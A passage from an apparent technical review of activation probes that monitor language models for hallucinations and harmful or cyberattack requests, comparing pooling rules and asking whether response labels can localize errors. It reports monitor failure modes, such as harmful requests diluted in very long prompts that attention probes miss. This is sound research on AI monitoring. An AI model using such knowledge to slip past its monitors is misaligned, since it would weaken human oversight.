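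Raising $K$ from 4 to 8 improved results, but raising it to 16 made them worse. Applying the variance penalty to harmful exchanges as well lowered the top-8 scores in chemistry on all three models. On more general tests of high-stakes conversations, where exchanges average about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, the full method beat the softmax-weighted loss by about one point or less and trailed the best competing probe by up to 1.4 points.

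The new method only slightly reduced the problem with technical terms. He and colleagues wrote 448 plainly harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to fix a typo, around 64 alarming biological terms. All the probes and a fine-tuned classifier did worse on these prompts. The new method's AUROC was 1.5 points higher than that of the softmax-weighted loss on Llama and 2.7 points higher on Qwen3.

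He and colleagues also plot scores token by token for a few exchanges. When a novelist asks for names of invented diseases, the softmax-weighted probe raises a false alarm over "Neo-Ebola" and the new probe does not. Most of the probes still wrongly flag a player who asks for advice on a video game about spreading a virus, because the alarming language continues through the whole conversation and many windows score high.

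## Attention pooling and pooling of hidden states before scoring

Softmax pooling takes each token's weight from its own score, so the highest-scoring token always gets the most weight. Attention pooling learns the weights separately from the scores. In its simplest form, an attention probe has two learned vectors, a query $\mathbf{q}$ and a value vector $\mathbf{v}$, and computes

$$a_i = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{h}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{h}_j}}, \qquad v_i = \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{h}_i, \qquad S = b + \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

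The weights $a_i$ are positive and sum to 1, and the values $v_i$ can be any number. If the query equals $\mathbf{v}/\tau$, attention pooling is softmax pooling at temperature $\tau$.

Ilse and colleagues proposed a version for multiple instance learning that averages vectors instead of scores. It computes $\mathbf{z} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{h}_i$ and passes $\mathbf{z}$ to a classifier, called the head. A small network sets the weights:

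$$a_i \propto \exp\big(\mathbf{u}^\top \tanh(V\mathbf{h}_i)\big),$$

where training sets the vector $\mathbf{u}$ and the matrix $V$. They wanted a rule that could adapt to the data, since the maximum and the mean are fixed in advance. A gated variant multiplies the tanh by a sigmoid of a second projection, because tanh is nearly a straight line between −1 and 1 and may not capture complex relations.

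### Where the nonlinearity sits

With a linear head, the order of pooling and scoring makes no difference, just as with the mean, because the weights sum to 1:

$$\mathbf{w}^\top \sum_i a_i \mathbf{h}_i + b = \sum_i a_i\,(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b).$$

Attention pooling followed by a linear head is an attention probe with $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{w}$, so every token has a value even though the network never computes it.

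With a nonlinear head, pooling before scoring can give a different result from scoring before pooling. Take two tokens with hidden states (2, 0) and (0, 2), each with a weight of one half, and a head that computes $|x_1 - x_2| - 1$, which a network with two hidden units can do. Each token alone scores 1, so scoring first gives 1 and the verdict "wrong". The pooled vector is (1, 1), which scores −1 and gets the verdict "fine". The token scores can't explain that verdict, since each token alone would be judged "wrong".

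A network can be nonlinear and still give each token a value if the nonlinear part comes before pooling. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) pass each hidden state through a small MLP and then apply the query and value vectors to its output. They use several heads, each a pair of query and value vectors, and add up the results. A token's share of the score is its weight times its value, summed over all heads.

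### Weight, value or product

An attention probe gives each token a weight and a value, and the token score could be the weight, the value or their product. Ilse and colleagues use the weight. They say that in a positive bag, the instances likely to be positive should get high weights, and they call the weights a proxy for instance scores.

The table shows an invented attention probe on the Curie response, with $b = 0$. For each token, the last row gives the response score minus the score without that token.

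| Token | She | was | born | in | Warsaw | in | 1871 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Value | 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.02 |
| Effect of the token | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −1.40 | −0.03 | 2.61 | −0.01 |

The products add up to 1.26, a probability of 0.78, so the probe correctly classifies the response as wrong. The highest weight is on "1871", but the second highest is on "Warsaw", which the probe counts as evidence that the answer is right. If the model had written "1867" instead, with the same 60% weight but a value of −3, the score would be −2.34 and the probability 0.09. Attention weights have no sign, so they can't distinguish a wrong year from a right one.

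The value has a sign, but here the highest value is on "She". This barely affects the score, because "She" has a weight of only 0.01 and adds 0.06. The gradient on a token's value is $(P - Y)\,a_i$, which is −0.13 for "1871" and −0.002 for "She". In a correct response the gradient on "She" would be just as small, so training hardly corrects the value of a token with such a low weight.

The product of weight and value avoids both problems, but it depends on where the values' zero point is set. If the values have their own bias term, adding 4 to it and subtracting 4 from $b$ leaves every response score unchanged, because the weights sum to 1. But the product for "Warsaw" changes from −0.60 to +0.60, so the response scores don't determine its sign.

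The effect of leaving a token out does not have this ambiguity. With $b = 0$ it equals

$$\frac{a_i\,(v_i - S)}{1 - a_i},$$

and a shift in all the values cancels in the difference. Without "1871" the score falls from 1.26 to −1.35, and the verdict changes. Without "Warsaw" it rises to 2.66. This calculation removes the token only from the pool. The later hidden states still contain whatever the language model carried forward from it.

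### Additive pooling

With a nonlinear head after pooling, only the weights remain as a number per token. Additive multiple instance learning, which Javed and colleagues proposed in 2022 for images of tissue, moves the sum outside the head:

$$S = b + \sum_i g(a_i \mathbf{h}_i) \quad\text{instead of}\quad S = b + g\Big(\sum_i a_i \mathbf{h}_i\Big).$$

Each term is one token's signed contribution, and these contributions sum exactly to the response score. In the two-token example, with $g$ as $|x_1 - x_2|$ and $b = -1$, each token contributes 1 and the score is 1, so the tokens' contributions no longer contradict the verdict.

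If $g$ is a ReLU network without biases, then $g(a_i\mathbf{h}_i) = a_i\,g(\mathbf{h}_i)$, because scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by the same factor. The additive model is then an attention probe with a nonlinear value. A token with near-zero attention weight contributes almost nothing, so a hidden value like the 6 on "She" no longer produces a high token score.

With additive pooling, the head can no longer respond to a combination of features unless a single token has all of them. This may matter less for text than for image patches, since a hidden state already contains information about earlier words. Each token's contribution to the score is exact, but the largest contributions can still come from the wrong tokens, for example when the probe relies on a full stop.

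### How the weights train

The gradient on a token's query score, $q_i = \mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{h}_i$, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_i} = (P - Y)\,a_i\,\Big(v_i - \sum_j a_j v_j\Big).$$

When $\mathbf{q}$ starts near zero, the attention weights are nearly equal, so the probe initially trains like mean pooling. The query gets a useful gradient only once the values differ across tokens.

In a bad response, the update then moves weight towards tokens whose values are above the response's average. If "Warsaw" happens to have a high value and "1871" a low one, weight moves away from the year. Pseudo-labels and softmax pooling have the same kind of self-confirmation. In a good response, the update moves weight towards tokens with low values, which are the strongest evidence that the answer is correct, so training itself puts high weights on correct tokens.

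If one token in a good response wrongly gets a high score, a maximum loss on that response can fall only if the token's score does. An attention probe can instead reduce the loss by lowering the token's attention weight, leaving its value high.

### Attention probes on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested what happens to the weights when inputs are much longer than those in training. Their probes detect whether prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash request help with cyberattacks, so each bag is a prompt instead of a response. The attack prompts used for training have fewer than 10,000 tokens, but the long test prompts average more than 900,000 and are mostly computer code.

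Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a 100-token harmful request whose tokens have query scores 5 higher than the other tokens. The request gets 94% of the attention weight. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same request gets 1.6%. If the request's tokens have a value of 4 and all others have a value of −4, the score drops from 3.5 in the short prompt to −3.9 in the long one.

For this problem Kramár and colleagues propose MultiMax, which removes the weights and takes the highest value for each of $H$ heads:

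$$S = b + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_i\, \mathbf{v}_h^\top \mathbf{y}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the MLP's output for token $i$. With one head, this is the maximum over token scores from an MLP probe. With more heads, up to $H$ tokens share the score.

They also apply attention within windows. Each head takes the attention-weighted average of the values in every run of ten tokens, and the probe takes the maximum over windows. If a token's query score is 5 above those of the other nine, it gets 94% of the window's weight, however long the prompt is. A single token can therefore push the probe's score over the threshold, which is very difficult with a plain average over 16 tokens.

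The table compares these designs. The test error averages nine kinds of mistake and gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starts and kept the run with the lowest validation error.

| Probe | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
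| Attention | 0.0% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Trained with attention, MultiMax at test | 43.97% | 0.0% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax in training and at test | 7.76% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| The same with 20 heads | 82.14% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
| Attention within windows | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.64% |

Kramár and colleagues write that softmax weighting over-triggers on long inputs, but in their results the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the long attacks. The misses fit their other reason for MultiMax, that a small harmful part is diluted in a long prompt.

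MultiMax removes the dilution but, like any maximum, is sensitive to stray high values, which have many chances to occur in a 900,000-token prompt. Windows with attention performed much better than both. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better still, but at 22 times the training cost.

In the row with attention in training and MultiMax at test, the probe takes a maximum over token values, many of which had little effect on its output during training because their attention weights were low. False alarms rose from none to 44% on long harmless prompts and from 3% to 70% on harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Training with MultiMax from the start brought the second figure back to 3%. Excessive values on low-weight tokens would produce this pattern, though Kramár and colleagues did not inspect individual tokens. Using an attention probe's values as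 token scores carries the same risk.

### Attention against a plain average

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found a case where attention pooling did consistently worse than mean pooling, even though attention can reproduce the mean by setting $\mathbf{q}$ to zero. Their probes predict whether a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, will label a model's answer unsafe. To make probes portable between models, they replace each hidden state with a list of its angles to 600 reference examples. Each dataset has 600 training responses, with far fewer of one label than the other.

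On these features, single-head attention had a much lower AUROC than a linear probe on the mean-pooled tokens. Bakker and Louizos suspected that label imbalance was the cause. If unsafe responses are rare and the evidence is in only a few of their tokens, training does little to steer the query toward those tokens. Weighting both classes equally in the loss helped attention substantially but did not generally help the mean-pooled probe. Neither this nor stronger regularization closed the gap. On one of the two datasets, attention nearly matched mean pooling on short answers but did much worse on long ones.

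On ordinary hidden states, attention pooling and mean pooling scored about the same, so Bakker and Louizos don't regard the result as a general failure of attention. Those hidden states have 2,048 to 4,096 entries, so the size of a query over 600 features doesn't by itself account for the result. Class imbalance explains part of the loss in this experiment, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained probes on a balanced set of 10,000 safe and 10,000 unsafe responses. On Qwen2.5-32B's answers to jailbreak prompts, the attention probe reached a response-level AUROC of 0.965 and the mean-pooled probe reached 0.982. But they trained the attention probe for one epoch (one pass through the data) and the mean-pooled probe for 200. Since the query learns only after the values do, one epoch may have been too few for the attention probe.

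### A maximum for each feature

Fujikawa and Sato give up weights altogether and take a separate maximum for each of 256 learned features:

$$u_{ij} = \max(0,\ W_j^\top \mathbf{h}_i), \qquad m_j = \max_i\, u_{ij}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{256} w_j m_j.$$

Here $u_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $j$ on token $i$. The pooled value of feature 12 might come from the year and that of feature 40 from the full stop, so the 256 numbers in the pooled vector can come from many different tokens. The design is close to MultiMax with 256 heads, except that an output weight $w_j$ can be negative, so a strong feature can count as evidence that the response is right.

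The factor of $(T/s)^2$ between the squared gradients, mentioned earlier, comes from comparing derivatives feature by feature. Under the maximum, the derivative of the score with respect to $w_j$ is $m_j$. Under the mean, it is the average of $u_{ij}$ over all $T$ tokens. If only $s$ tokens activate the feature, that average is at most of order $s/T$ times $m_j$. The gradient for $W_j$ behaves the same way, since it depends on one hidden state under the maximum and on an average over all tokens under the mean.

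The proof covers only positive responses and assumes that each feature is exactly zero on all but $s$ tokens, with strengths on those $s$ tokens between fixed bounds. A feature with random starting weights may well be active on half the tokens or more, in which case $T/s$ is at most 2 and the advantage mostly disappears. The assumption therefore fits a probe that has already learned selective features better than one at the start of training. Fujikawa and Sato also train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients and so cancels much of any constant difference in gradient size.

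With mean pooling, the choice between pooling before and after the feature layer changed AUROC by at most 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. With max pooling, computing the features before pooling raised AUROC by 0.7 to 5.7 points. On raw hidden states, max pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of twelve tests, probably because a single entry of a hidden state means little outside its own token.

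### Results on short answers

Fujikawa and Sato tested the detector on short answers that three models gave to questions from the four question-answering datasets that Niu and colleagues had used for HaMI, the top-$k$ detector. All methods used the same responses and labels. The table shows response-level AUROC, averaged over five training runs and the four datasets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.3-70B |
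|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 |
| SAPLMA | 0.818 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| HaMI, no scaling | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| HaMI, scaled by agreement | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Mean of features | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Maximum of features | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 |

The feature-wise maximum beat the mean and unscaled HaMI in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Scaled HaMI led on the smallest model, but it needs extra sampled answers. On one A100 GPU, scaled HaMI handled fewer than 0.3 responses per second, while the feature-wise maximum scored 2,500 to 5,300 per second once the hidden states were available.

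HaMI looks weaker in the re-test than in its original tests, where even the unscaled version beat the last-token detector SAPLMA in every case. The unscaled version's re-test average is 0.006 to 0.007 higher than SAPLMA's on the two smaller models and 0.014 lower on the largest. This casts doubt on how much HaMI's choice of tokens adds on short answers.

The mean of features beat unscaled HaMI in 11 of 12 combinations and lost the other by 0.001. Because the output layer is linear, averaging features and then scoring equals averaging the token scores $\sum_j w_j u_{ij}$. The mean-of-features detector is therefore an MLP probe with mean pooling, and it scores every token, as HaMI does. The answers are short, with a mean length of 6 to 35 tokens depending on the model and dataset, so averaging causes little dilution. Tuning may also have contributed, because Fujikawa and Sato searched over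 the number of features for the mean and the maximum but kept HaMI's published design.

### Results on long answers

LongFact, the fifth benchmark, contains prompts for detailed factual answers. Fujikawa and Sato ran it with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens. At the higher limit, the answers averaged 391, 922 and 983 tokens for the three models in order of size.

| Method | Llama 8B, 256 | Llama 8B, 1,024 | Mistral 12B, 256 | Mistral 12B, 1,024 | Llama 70B, 256 | Llama 70B, 1,024 |
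|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.648 | 0.748 | 0.619 | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.720 |
| HaMI, no scaling | 0.683 | 0.818 | 0.672 | 0.716 | 0.730 | 0.783 |
| Mean of features | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.742 |
| Maximum of features | 0.781 | 0.861 | 0.750 | 0.849 | 0.781 | 0.788 |

Every method that reads all the tokens beat the last-token probe, by 2 to 18 points. The last hidden state seems to hold enough information to judge a ten-token answer but not a full page. Taking the maximum scored highest in all six columns. Its lead over the mean was one point in the Llama 8B columns and grew from 8 to 12 points on Mistral. On the 70B model at 1,024 tokens, its lead over HaMI was half a point.

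The prompts and the share of hallucinated answers also differ between the two limits, so Fujikawa and Sato don't attribute the changes between columns to length. At 1,024 tokens, the training set contained only 69 hallucinated responses for Mistral and 35 for the 70B model, out of 1,000 before filtering. If the 70B test set has a similar share, it contains about 50 hallucinated responses. The standard error of an AUROC near 0.79 is then about 0.04, so a difference of half a point is too small to matter.

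The 35 are also surprising because it seems unlikely that more than 95% of thousand-token factual answers contain no error. GPT-5 mini, which had no reference answers here, may have missed isolated mistakes in long texts. If so, many offending tokens are in responses labelled good, which is the more damaging kind of label error for a token probe. A detector trained on such labels may learn to recognise answers that are bad throughout. Fujikawa and Sato write that independent human annotations would help determine whether the gains hold.

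### What the maximum gives up

The feature-wise maximum worked better than the alternatives at the response level in most of these tests, but it produces no score per token. One could try to recover token scores afterwards by summing the terms $w_j m_j$ that come from each token. Each of the 256 terms comes from the one token where feature $j$ was strongest, so the token scores would add up exactly to the response score.

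These credits can be misleading. Suppose a feature with output weight 2 has strength 1.5 on "1871" and 1.4 on the full stop. The year gets a credit of 3 and the full stop gets nothing, although without the year the feature would still contribute 2.8. If the strengths were swapped, the full stop would get all the credit. The training loss is nearly the same in both cases.

The mean-of-features detector still scores each token, but it loses about 2 points of response-level AUROC on short answers. It loses 12 points on Mistral's long answers because only a few of the 900 tokens being averaged are informative. The token scores are also not guaranteed to locate errors, since averaging pushes every token of a bad response up equally. Fujikawa and Sato did not test either detector against marked errors, and they leave to future work whether their features can help locate a factual error within a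 claim.

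## When response labels determine which tokens are at fault

The training rules described so far spread one response label over the tokens in different ways, but none of them adds information about where the error is. Whether the high scores fall on the erroneous token depends on what the hidden states contain and which other responses are in the training set.

### Two scorers with the same loss

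Two answers to the question about Marie Curie end in "1871 ." and "1867 .". A year scorer gives a logit of 3 to a wrong birth year and −3 to every other token. A stop scorer gives a logit of 3 to the full stop of a sentence with a wrong birth year and −3 to every other token.

| Answer and scorer | First six tokens | Year | Full stop | Maximum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, year scorer | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 0.05 |
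| Wrong answer, stop scorer | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Correct answer, either scorer | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0.05 |

The year scorer always locates the error and the stop scorer never does, yet their losses are equal. The argument has four premises:

1. The loss on a response depends only on its label and its pooled score.
2. The pooled score stays the same if two tokens swap scores.
3. The hidden state of a full stop differs after a wrong year and after a right one, and a probe can read the difference.
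4. The probe can represent either scorer.

The two scorers therefore have the same loss on every response. The training loss is the sum of these losses, so no amount of response-labelled data can distinguish the scorers.

The second premise holds for the maximum, the mean, the top-k average, noisy-OR, log-sum-exp and softmax pooling. It fails for the smoothness penalty that Niu and colleagues add in HaMI, but in this example the penalty makes matters worse. The year scorer's probabilities jump up at "1871" and down again at the full stop. The stop scorer's probabilities jump only once, at the full stop, because the response ends there, so its penalty is half as large. Such penalties suit data in which neighbours tend to share a label. This is reasonable for the medical images in *Sm* (Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues, 2024), where a diseased patch usually has diseased patches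 around it, but the tokens around a wrong year are not themselves wrong.

The third premise is the empirical one, and it probably holds only approximately. Suppose the year scorer catches every wrong year and the stop scorer misses 2 in 100. Each miss has a loss of 3.05 instead of 0.05, so the stop scorer's average loss on bad responses is 0.06 higher, and a thousand bad responses would be enough to detect the difference. If the stop scorer were more reliable, it would have the lower loss, and training would choose the full stop instead. More data make training more certain to choose the token that best predicts the response label.

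There is some reason to expect the probe to detect errors at the full stop rather than at the wrong tokens. A wrong year, city and name may be represented quite differently in the hidden states of those tokens, whereas "this sentence contains an error" could be a single direction in the hidden state of the full stop. A linear probe would learn one shared direction more easily than three separate ones, especially from a few hundred responses.

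### How token scores go wrong

The stop scorer is the simplest case of a later token that carries evidence of an earlier error. In a 400-token biography with a mistake at token 100, the evidence may persist from there to the end, and a loss on the maximum score is satisfied if any one of those 301 tokens scores high. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2019), in *In Defense of LSTMs for addressing Multiple Instance Learning Problems*, saw a similar effect in a recurrent network, which reads the members of a bag one at a time and keeps a running memory. When they plotted the memory after each step, it changed visibly once the network had read the digit that made the bag positive.

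Evidence of an error can also appear before the wrong token. A language model predicts each token from the hidden state at the previous one, so the last layer's state on the second "in" already contains the model's preference for "1871" over other years. A probe on a late layer may therefore flag "in". That would help a monitor that has to stop the model before it writes the error, but an evaluation against span labels counts it as a miss. HaMI's AUROC of 0.849 from the first token alone suggests that the signal can appear even earlier.

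A question about an obscure person may affect every token of the answer, because the model has little information to draw on. Write the token's logit as $z_i = d + e_i$, where $d$ measures the difficulty of the question and $e_i$ is specific to the token. The maximum is then $d + \max_i e_i$. If hard questions mostly get wrong answers, $d$ alone can give a high response-level AUROC. But $d$ is the same for every token in a response, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. The highest score goes to the token with the largest $e_i$, which could be "She".

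A probe that finds the right place may still mark too little of it. If a wrong name has four tokens, a high score on one of them is enough to make the maximum high. A probe that marks only that token has perfect precision on the name but 25% recall, and its loss is no higher than if it marked all four.

Finally, the probe may learn a style or topic that bad responses share, such as a city that appears only in wrong answers. Length can also mislead the probe, because longer responses are more likely to contain an error. A probe that gives high scores to late positions would classify a mixture of short and long responses fairly well without detecting any errors.

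### What theory guarantees about instances

If the tokens in a response were independent, the state of the full stop would contain no information about the year, and the two scorers would no longer tie. The scorer that used the full stop would fire equally often on good and bad responses and be penalized for firing on the good ones. Dependence also makes learning computationally harder. *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* (2008) cites a proof that learning axis-parallel rectangles, the kind of rule that Dietterich and colleagues used for musk molecules, is NP-hard when instances in a bag depend on one another. The tie is a separate problem, because more computing power would not break it.

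Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, examine which pooling rules can learn instance labels. They call a method learnable if, with enough data, its error comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable error, with any chosen confidence. They assume the method can learn to classify bags. Their main condition is that the prediction for an instance must be computable from that instance's features alone.

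From this they conclude that scoring instances and then taking the maximum or mean can learn instance labels if the instances are independent, but not if they may depend on one another. Pooling the features first can't learn them in either case, and neither can attention that multiplies the features before they reach the classifier. Only conjunctive pooling can learn instance labels when instances may be dependent. It scores each instance from its own features and then takes an attention-weighted sum of the scores, as does an attention probe that multiplies each token's value by its weight.

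Jang and Kwon tested these verdicts on synthetic bags of handwritten digits. The table gives AUROC for bags and for single instances.

| Method | Bags | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling, by Ilse and colleagues | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| TransMIL, a transformer over the instances | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Additive pooling | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.946 | 0.952 |

TransMIL is the best of the four at classifying bags but close to chance at classifying instances. Castro-Macías and colleagues observe the same imbalance in medical imaging and attribute it to researchers designing methods for bag classification and checking localization mainly by eye.

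It is less clear that the theory applies to hidden states. The theory implies that a maximum over token scores can't even learn to judge responses when the tokens depend on one another, but HaMI does so with an AUROC of up to 0.90. This is probably because the language model has already encoded the dependence in the hidden states, so the pooling rule doesn't have to account for it.

Jang and Kwon also prove that no method can learn instance labels if a recurrent network extracts the features, because each instance's features then contain information from the others. A transformer's hidden states also contain information from other tokens. If the instance is the token itself, the result therefore means that no probe on hidden states can learn the token labels, whatever its pooling rule. If the instance is the hidden state, a probe can meet the condition that each instance's features contain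 only its own information, but the stop scorer meets it too, since it uses only the state of the full stop.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) face the same gap in *LadderMIL*. They train an instance classifier for tissue slides by giving the slide's label to the 5% to 20% of patches with the highest attention. They argue that the classifier is learnable because it scores each patch from the patch's own features. That condition is necessary for learnability, but meeting it doesn't ensure that the high-attention patches are the diseased ones.

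The difference in learnability between attention pooling and conjunctive pooling also disappears when the classifier is linear, because both then give the same logit, as the previous section showed, and are trained with the same loss. They still differ in which number is read as the token score, and much of conjunctive pooling's advantage may come from reading the value or the product.

The positive result also has problems. Jang and Kwon define the training pairs for an instance as its features and the label of its bag, so under their definitions a full stop that predicts the response label well would count as a success. If the target is the true token label instead, the two scorers are a counterexample, because putting the attention weight and the high value on "1871" or on the full stop gives the same response score. The proof for dependent instances also uses an inequality that needs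 a bound on how much each term can vary, but it substitutes the average error, which is close to zero, for that bound. I would treat the guarantee as a conjecture supported by one set of experiments with digits.

One of their measurements does carry over, as a warning that including context in the instance scores can make it harder to find the instances at fault. On synthetic web-traffic data, where the instances are points in time, they measured how well each variant ranked the points that belong to an anomaly, with 1 as a perfect ranking. The basic model scored 0.676. Adding context with a recurrent network lowered the score to 0.523 when the model predicted from the network's output, but raised it to 0.714 when the model used that output only for the attention weights.

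### Labelling openings instead of tokens

The tie between the year and the full stop matters less if the question for each token is whether the response contains an error up to that point, rather than whether the token itself is wrong. For the Curie response, the answer is no for the first six tokens and yes for "1871" and the full stop, so the error is at "1871", the first token with a yes.

Jia and colleagues define their labels this way for the steps of mathematical solutions, and they prove that response labels can be enough to learn them. Their loss is cross-entropy on softmax pooling over probabilities, at temperature $\alpha$. The proof assumes that, for any set of harmless instances, a bad response containing one of them is at most $M$ times as probable as a good response containing one (the M-Assumption). If this holds for some finite $M$ and $\alpha$ is small enough, the true labels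 are the only minimum of the expected loss, except on instances that never occur.

For the Curie response at $\alpha = 0.2$, a probability of 1 on "1871" alone, or on the full stop alone, gives a loss of 0.046. A probability of 1 on both gives 0.020. The softened loss is therefore lower when every position from the error onwards scores high than when only one does, whereas a plain maximum gives the same loss in all three cases. Extending the high scores back to the second "in" would reduce the loss by another 0.009. But a correct answer that starts with the same words would then have a loss of 3.1 because of that token, so the extension reduces the total loss only if wrong answers with this opening outnumber correct ones by about 350 to 1.

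At a temperature of $\alpha = 1$, the same extension lowers the loss as soon as incorrect responses outnumber correct ones by 1.2 to 1. A high temperature therefore leads the probe to flag the harmless openings of bad responses. Long responses need a lower temperature than short ones, since at $\alpha = 0.2$ a 400-token response whose only wrong token is the last gets a pooled probability of only 0.27. Jia and colleagues note that their solutions rarely have more than a few dozen steps, and they leave open how to handle larger bags.

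The M-Assumption is also why the theorem doesn't apply to token labels. If "wrong" means only the year itself, the full stop after a wrong year is a harmless instance that never occurs in a good response, so no finite $M$ exists. For openings, the assumption requires the model to sometimes finish each correct opening correctly, which becomes less likely as responses get longer. If 1% of tokens are errors, a 400-token response that starts well is about 55 times as likely to end up bad as good.

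Jia and colleagues tested several pooling rules on 30,000 solutions, half of them with errors, and derived the response labels from human step labels. Softmax pooling at $\alpha = 0.2$ was best at finding the first error and came close to a model trained on the step labels. Of the temperatures they tried, this one did best on the test benchmark. For their main experiments they chose $\alpha = 1$ using one part of the benchmark, because their training data had no step labels. Response labels may be enough to train such a scorer, but setting its temperature still required knowing where some errors were.

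### Conditions that favour localization

Good and bad answers to the same prompt help most when they begin with the same words. A hidden state depends only on the text so far, so "She was born in Warsaw in" produces identical states whether the next token is 1867 or 1871. A scorer that relies on any of those six tokens gives both answers the same score, and its total loss on the pair can't fall below 1.39. The year scorer and the full-stop scorer reach 0.10. Only three of the 255 possible label patterns for the Curie response are consistent with the pair's labels. They mark the year, the full stop or both.

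Such pairs remove the question's difficulty and topic as shortcuts. They also remove the early signal on the token before the error, though it may survive when the two answers are worded differently and so share fewer states. They don't prevent later tokens from carrying the error. They exist only for questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. With six sampled answers per question, the number Niu and colleagues use, a model that is right half the time gives at least one right and one wrong answer for 97% of questions, while a model that is right 95% of the time does so for only 26%.

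Good responses to other prompts can supply harmless look-alikes of suspicious tokens, such as correct years in similar sentences or other true statements about Warsaw. This is Doran and Ray's condition on harmless instances. Their minimum fraction $\gamma$ corresponds roughly to $M = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, so $\gamma = 0.1$ means $M = 9$. Look-alikes stop the probe from flagging a topic, a style or every year it sees. They don't correct the stop scorer, because a full stop whose state records an error has no look-alike in a correct response. They keep the probe from relying on the difficulty of the question only if some of the good responses answer equally hard questions.

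Features with little context work against the stop scorer. If the state of the full stop doesn't record the year, only the year itself can get a high score. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars similarly trained a recurrent network on whole bags, then gave it one instance at a time so that earlier instances couldn't affect the score. On colon tissue patches, where the task was to find a certain type of cell, this reached a mean instance accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 85.0% for a fully supervised model and 65.4% for an attention model.

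The same trick doesn't quite work for text, because "1871" is wrong only in context, here as Marie Curie's birth year. The probe therefore needs a state that combines the year with that context. A compromise is to run each sentence through the language model separately, together with the question. An error in one sentence then can't affect the scores in the next, but the response labels still can't determine whether the year or the full stop within a sentence is at fault. Reducing the context also doesn't stop the probe from relying on topic words, which are easy to recognise without any context.

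A roughly known witness rate limits how many tokens can score high. It rules out a probe that flags every token of an answer to a hard question, and it can be used to set k so that a top-k rule marks all four tokens of a wrong name. It doesn't show where the tokens at fault are. If exactly one token in the Curie response is at fault, 8 patterns remain instead of 255, including one that marks the year and one that marks the full stop. Adding the correct answer with the same opening leaves only these two patterns.

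At that point a single span label would be enough to choose between the two scorers, because they disagree on every bad response. A small annotated set could therefore be very useful for selecting a layer, a temperature or a training run, even if it is far too small to train a probe.

### Bad responses without an offending token

The standard multiple-instance assumption is that a bad response contains at least one token at fault. This can fail when a response leaves something out. Suppose a model is asked where and when Marie Curie was born and answers, "She was born in Warsaw." Every word is true, but a grader who expects a date will mark the answer wrong. Although no token is at fault, a maximum loss still raises the score of some token, probably the full stop, since its hidden state can encode that the sentence ended without a date. A high score there is arguably right, because that is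 where the model stopped too early. Counting the choice to end the response as a separate instance could make the assumption true, but annotators who mark spans of text would have no span to mark for it.

When a response states a false relation between real entities, too many tokens could be at fault, rather than none. "Pierre Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911" becomes true if we change the name to Marie or the year to 1903, and both names and both years appear in plenty of correct answers. An annotator could reasonably mark the name, the year or the whole sentence, so span labels have to follow some convention. A model that reads from left to right can only detect the conflict when it reaches the year, so its probe will tend to flag the year. That agrees with the definition by openings, since everything before "1911" could still have become a true sentence. Features with little context couldn't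 detect this error at all.

Some responses are harmful only because of how their sentences combine. One sentence might recommend bleach and another might recommend adding an ammonia cleaner to the same bucket, which would produce toxic gas. *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* describes generalized multiple instance learning for such cases, where a bag is positive only if it contains an instance of each of several concepts.

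A maximum over context-free scores can't represent this. For example, one bag might contain only bleach, another only ammonia and a third both, with only the third harmful. The lowest total loss the maximum can reach is 1.39, by giving either product a probability of 0.5 and the other 0. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars ran a similar experiment with bags that were positive only if they contained both a 3 and a 6. Their recurrent network misclassified 3.5% of bags, while two attention models misclassified 27% and 29%. A language model's hidden states also carry information about earlier text, so a token probe could succeed here, but it would put the high score on whichever product comes second.

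The assumption can fail in good responses too. Jia and colleagues point out that language models sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A label based on the final answer then marks every step as correct, including the faulty one, and training lowers the score of the kind of step the probe should find.

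## Localization measured against span annotations

Response-level labels don't specify where in a response an error occurs. Measuring how well a probe locates errors therefore requires comparing its token scores with span annotations not used in its training.

### Designing the test

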